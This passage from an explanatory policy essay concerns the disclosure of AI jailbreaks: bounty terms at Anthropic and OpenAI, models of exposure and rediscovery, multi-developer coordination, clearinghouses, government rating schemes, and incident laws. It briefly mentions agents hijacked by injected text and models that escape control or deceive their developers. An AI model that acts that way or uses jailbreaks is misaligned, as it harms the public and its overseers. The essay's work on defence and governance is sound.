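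Sharing a technique with vetted researchers still allows it to be checked in the most detail, but only the researchers given access can do that checking. Grover's team shared the largest version of its model this way for several months, with researchers who asked by email, and later released it to everyone. CNAS proposes a more formal arrangement, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and authorize public disclosure. This arrangement would have helped in the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak. The public would still have to trust the agencies, and the NSA, which also gathers intelligence by breaking into computers, might want to keep a useful technique secret.

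Aggregate statistics about jailbreaks give attackers very little help. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent organization to publish how often researchers jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the developer takes to fix them. The figures would be easy to misread, since a model with many reported jailbreaks may have attracted more researchers. But the fix times would be valuable even without technical details. If developers fixed published jailbreaks no faster than private ones, the argument that public pressure speeds up fixes would be much weaker.

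### When each conclusion follows

Counting holder-days makes the argument about pressure more precise. Suppose M attackers have it already or will soon find it, and publication would give it to A more. The developer would take L days to fix it in private but only S days after publication. If all of them have the technique from the start and the fix is complete, publication reduces the total exposure when

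(M + A) × S < M × L

which is the same as A/M < L/S − 1. If publication cuts the time to a fix from 60 days to 3, the right-hand side is 19. Publishing then reduces exposure as long as it creates fewer than 19 new attackers for each existing one.

If the fix is incomplete and 5% of attempts still succeed for a year afterward, this adds the equivalent of about 18 days of full exposure in both cases, and the limit falls from 19 new attackers per existing one to about 2.7. If no fix is possible, L and S no longer matter, and every new attacker increases the exposure.

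The ratio of A to M depends largely on how hard the technique is to rediscover. When a technique is easy to find, many attackers already have it and publication adds relatively few. When finding it takes months of expert work, M may be zero, and publication can only add attackers. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a game between software vendors, users and a hacker, similarly finds that disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws.

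The harm from publishing a jailbreak depends on its capability gain, meaning what it lets attackers do that existing tools don't. If it adds nothing, publishing does little harm, and letting outsiders check the developer's claims is enough reason to publish. Anthropic's account of Amazon's jailbreak implies that full publication would have been nearly harmless. Skeptics could have used the report to test that account, but publication would have been dangerous if Anthropic was wrong. Someone, preferably not the developer, therefore has to test the capability gain in private before publication.

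The case for publishing a technique in full is strongest when the technique takes little effort to rediscover, adds little to what attackers can do, or has a fix that blocks variants as well as the original prompt. Withholding the details is better when a technique is hard to find, adds a lot to what attackers can do, and has only a partial fix. A researcher can then still publish the severity and the time to fix.

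The hardest case is a technique that is easy to find, very dangerous and impossible to block. Publishing it would help the attackers who haven't found it yet, while secrecy would protect people only until those attackers looked for it. The developer of a hosted model would have to restrict access to verified users or withdraw the model, whether or not the researcher published.

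## Who is told, in what order, and under what rules

A researcher who does not make a jailbreak public still has to tell the developer, or the technique will keep working. How she reports it depends on whose model it is and what harm the jailbreak allows. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The terms below date from between March and August 2026.

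| Program | What it covers | Who can report | Top payment | Publishing later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | New universal jailbreaks that produce detailed biological answers | Applicants Anthropic accepts | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Anyone | None offered | No stated terms |
| Anthropic's cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
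| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Applicants OpenAI accepts | $50,000 | Only with OpenAI's consent |

### Reporting to Anthropic or OpenAI

Suppose the researcher has a universal jailbreak that gets detailed biological answers from Claude. She applies to Anthropic's bounty program on HackerOne, a platform that handles such programs for many companies. If Anthropic accepts her, she signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives the test questions and free access to a copy of the company's latest model and classifiers. Anthropic grades the answers she extracts for detail and accuracy, using an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. The top payment is more than double the $15,000 maximum in an earlier version of the program.

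Anthropic also wants the bounty to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. But the bounty pays only for new ones, so someone who spots a jailbreak on an obscure forum may earn nothing for reporting it, even though the report would be useful evidence that the technique's discoverability had jumped.

A researcher could also report a jailbreak outside the bounty. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where anyone can submit a universal biological jailbreak. Gleave and Barton-Cooper therefore overstate the problem, in Anthropic's case, when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. But the page with the form doesn't promise a reply, a payment or a date after which the researcher may publish.

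Researchers report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to a separate HackerOne program, which Anthropic announced when the export controls ended. The program's rules resemble those for ordinary software flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws in its systems and asks only to coordinate the timing, so the biology bounty is the exception to its usual practice.

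El lado del mal calls the cyber program a bounty, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe it as uncompensated. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without a legitimate and well-paid channel, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. By that reasoning, Anthropic should pay for cyber jailbreaks too, although some researchers may value the right to publish more than a fee.

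In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into an ongoing private program. In the previous round, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, participants had to find a single prompt that would get a fresh chat to answer five questions without triggering moderation. That round's non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

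OpenAI (2026) also runs a public bounty for safety problems, such as text that hijacks an AI agent into leaking its user's data. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. Requiring a specific fix could exclude some of the worst jailbreaks, because a general weakness in a model often doesn't have one.

Rewards for jailbreaks are now comparable to those for software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's base payment for a critical flaw in a core product goes up to $30,000, and that only exceptional findings with bonuses reach $172,000. A universal biology jailbreak therefore earns more than most critical software flaws.

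Bounties often pay only the first person to report a flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest reserved its full prize for the first universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's general software bounty also pays only the first reporter of a flaw. This saves money but discourages the second finder from reporting, even though a second report is the best evidence that other people can find the technique. A small payment for independent duplicate reports would give developers a better estimate of the chance of rediscovery, though they would need to guard against friends who share a technique and report it separately.

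### When the developer has no channel

Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that any disclosure programs at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks. They tried Google's alternatives. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment and can't track the report. Another form takes complaints that a reply broke the law in the user's country, with a warning that Google may not act. Neither has a place to describe the technique, so Google's staff would see one bad output and have to work out how it was produced.

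Google's stated reason, that jailbreaks need long-term work by several disciplines, justifies not promising a quick fix more than it justifies refusing reports. A company that can't fix a weakness for a year could still use a report to watch for people exploiting it.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that developers leave jailbreak reports unanswered partly because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help a victim prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, before walking back its support. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Reports would also go unanswered if safety teams were underfunded.

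### Legal protection for researchers

Looking for a jailbreak usually means asking a model for things its developer forbids, so a researcher may break the usage policy before she has anything to report. Software companies deal with this through a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Anthropic's general bounty includes one, but the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and refers people who find them to an email address. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a researcher that the promise doesn't cover work on jailbreaks.

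In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over the authorized work.

The protection applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the researcher wants to know whether her Claude jailbreak also works on Gemini, she needs Google's permission as well as Anthropic's. Without it, she has to either break Google's rules to test the jailbreak or warn Google without knowing whether it works.

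### A technique that works on several companies' models

If a jailbreak also works on other developers' models, every affected developer has a reason to know. Gleave and Barton-Cooper find it unclear whether the biology bounties let a participant tell a second company about a jailbreak she has submitted to the first. Anthropic's cyber program explicitly allows this, and its general bounty explicitly allows participants to tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' services.

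Each warning also adds people who could leak the technique. If every company told has an independent 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

where n is the number of companies. That is about 10% for five companies and 45% for thirty.

The value of warning one more company depends on what it can do with the warning. As an invented example, suppose the warning carries a 2% chance of a leak, and a leak would add 10,000 holder-days of exposure across all the affected models. The warning then adds 200 holder-days on average. If 20 attackers already have the technique and the warning lets the company fix its model 30 days sooner, it prevents 600. If the company can't block the technique, the warning prevents none unless the company responds by restricting or withdrawing the model. A real estimate should also count a holder-day on a highly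 capable model for more than one on a weak model.

The calculation suggests telling the developers of the most capable affected models first, provided they can act. A developer that has already released its model's weights mostly can't, so it comes later. It may deserve an early warning if it is about to release another model with the same weakness.

When companies are told in stages, those told last stay exposed for longer, and they may reasonably suspect that a competitor arranged the order. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that a coordinator notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. This is fairer, but it gives all of them the secret at once, and the slowest company may then ask for a longer embargo on behalf of all the others.

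A coordinator could send fewer warnings by testing the technique on each company's model and contacting only the companies whose models are affected. It could also limit what it tells most staff at each company. An executive deciding whether to delay a product needs to know how serious the jailbreak is and when a fix will be ready, while only the engineers building the fix need the prompts.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers a similar problem in software. When the same kind of flaw appears across many projects, the company aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need before the flaw becomes public. This works best when someone can list the projects, but nobody has a full list of the products built on a given language model.

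### Proposals for a shared clearinghouse

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement now provides such a process for its members. Researchers outside the member companies can't submit reports through it, and companies outside the Forum don't receive what members share.

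Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, check who is submitting them, and grade them with help from outside specialists. It would then coordinate the fix under a limited embargo, pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers, and help them publish afterwards. No single company could bury a finding indefinitely. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an attractive target for thieves and intelligence services.

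*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The paper considers this urgent partly because a jailbreak that works on one provider's model can also work on another's.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing coordination process, which avoids having to build a new institution. Gleave and Barton-Cooper caution that the tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

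Developers could make smaller changes sooner. Gleave and Barton-Cooper ask them to publish their grading rubrics and to let bounty participants notify governments and other affected developers. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert, and the developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert. Public statistics would include the number of overrulings, so a company that routinely played down jailbreaks would risk its reputation. For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic's published severity scale already meets part of the request.

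### When governments hear about a jailbreak

Under CNAS's proposal for the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA would reproduce reported jailbreaks. They would also meet with model providers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

CNAS would have the agencies rate a jailbreak on four measures. "Universality" is how many kinds of request it works for, and "depth" is whether it keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is. "Diffusion", the measure closest to discoverability, is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

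The Diffusion scale runs from a single sophisticated team, through semicapable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique and finally an openly published prompt. It therefore has a level for a jailbreak circulating in a private chat group, which the published descriptions of the industry frameworks lack. It also ranks a published prompt as worse than a published technique, because more people can use the prompt. But like Anthropic's July draft, it gives no clear rating to a technique that only one team knows but anyone could find in an afternoon.

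The government's response would depend on the rating. At the model level, it could mean blocking the technique, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, or cutting off public access. These options would have given officials alternatives to the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. CNAS doesn't specify which rating should trigger which response, so a dispute like the one over Amazon's jailbreak could still arise.

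In June, Anthropic voluntarily promised some early notice. It said it would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the appropriate government counterparts, and share its new safeguards with them for testing. It set no deadline for the notice and did not define "significant", although its severity scale could eventually provide a definition.

Laws on AI incidents mostly require reports after harm occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where someone tampers with or steals a model, or where the model escapes control or deceives its developer. A jailbreak that a researcher finds and reports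 doesn't qualify by itself, but the harm would qualify if a terrorist used the jailbreak to kill dozens of people.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The act probably would not cover a jailbreak that has caused no harm, either.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Signatories also have to update their safety report on a model if they have reason to believe their justification for accepting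 its risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could meet that condition, so the code may bring some jailbreaks to regulators' attention before anyone misuses them.

None of these laws uses discoverability to decide what a developer has to report. The incident rules don't cover a technique until someone causes harm with it, whether any beginner could find it or it took a specialist months.

### Letting discoverability set the deadline

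The closest precedent for tying an embargo to discoverability comes from software. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days, down from 90, before disclosing high- and critical-severity flaws that it reports to other organizations, and 45 days for less serious ones. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the company's reasons are that AI models now help people write fixes faster and that a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found by someone else using another.

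Anthropic shortened the deadlines for all flaws because rediscovery had become more common. It doesn't rate how easily someone could find each flaw, but it does adjust for some other circumstances. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target falls to seven days. Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, but may publish sooner if the details are already public. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

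Deadlines also need someone to enforce them. Anthropic was still holding reports of serious flaws after its old 90-day limit had passed, and in November it began giving the maintainers responsible for them 30 more days before it would publish. A researcher dealing with a stubborn developer might face the same choice between publishing a dangerous flaw on time and letting the deadline slip.

No AI developer or standards body is known to have adopted a rule that links a jailbreak's discoverability score to a deadline, and the published text of Anthropic's draft severity scale doesn't include one. Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response. It has committed to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels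 around the clock.

A developer could derive one from the rediscovery formula. If it is willing to accept a probability p that an attacker finds the technique before the fix, the time it can allow is

t = −ln(1 − p) × T / H

where T is the average number of search hours per find and H is the number of hours attackers search each week. With p at 10% and attackers searching for 10 hours a week, the deadlines are as follows.

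| Average search time for the technique | Time to fix it |
|---|---|
| 50 hours | About 4 days |
| 500 hours | About 5 weeks |
| 5,000 hours | About a year |

Nobody knows H, so the exact dates are unreliable. If attackers search ten times as much, every deadline becomes a tenth as long. The ratio between the rows is more reliable, and it suggests that a single 30-day rule would be too slow for jailbreaks that are easy to find. The year in the last row also doesn't justify waiting if the developer could fix the vulnerability in a week. This is another reason to let discoverability shorten a deadline but never extend it.

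The score would have to leave out secrecy, which Anthropic's July draft counts. Otherwise the reporter's silence would become a reason to extend it. The difficulty of rediscovering the technique doesn't have this problem, but someone other than the developer should estimate it, since a high estimate would give the developer more time.

If a developer misses the deadline for a fix, the researcher or a coordinator could also announce how serious the jailbreak is, which models it affects and how long the developer has known, without publishing the technique. If the technique has already leaked in full, an embargo protects very little, and the coordinator should tell every affected developer that day.
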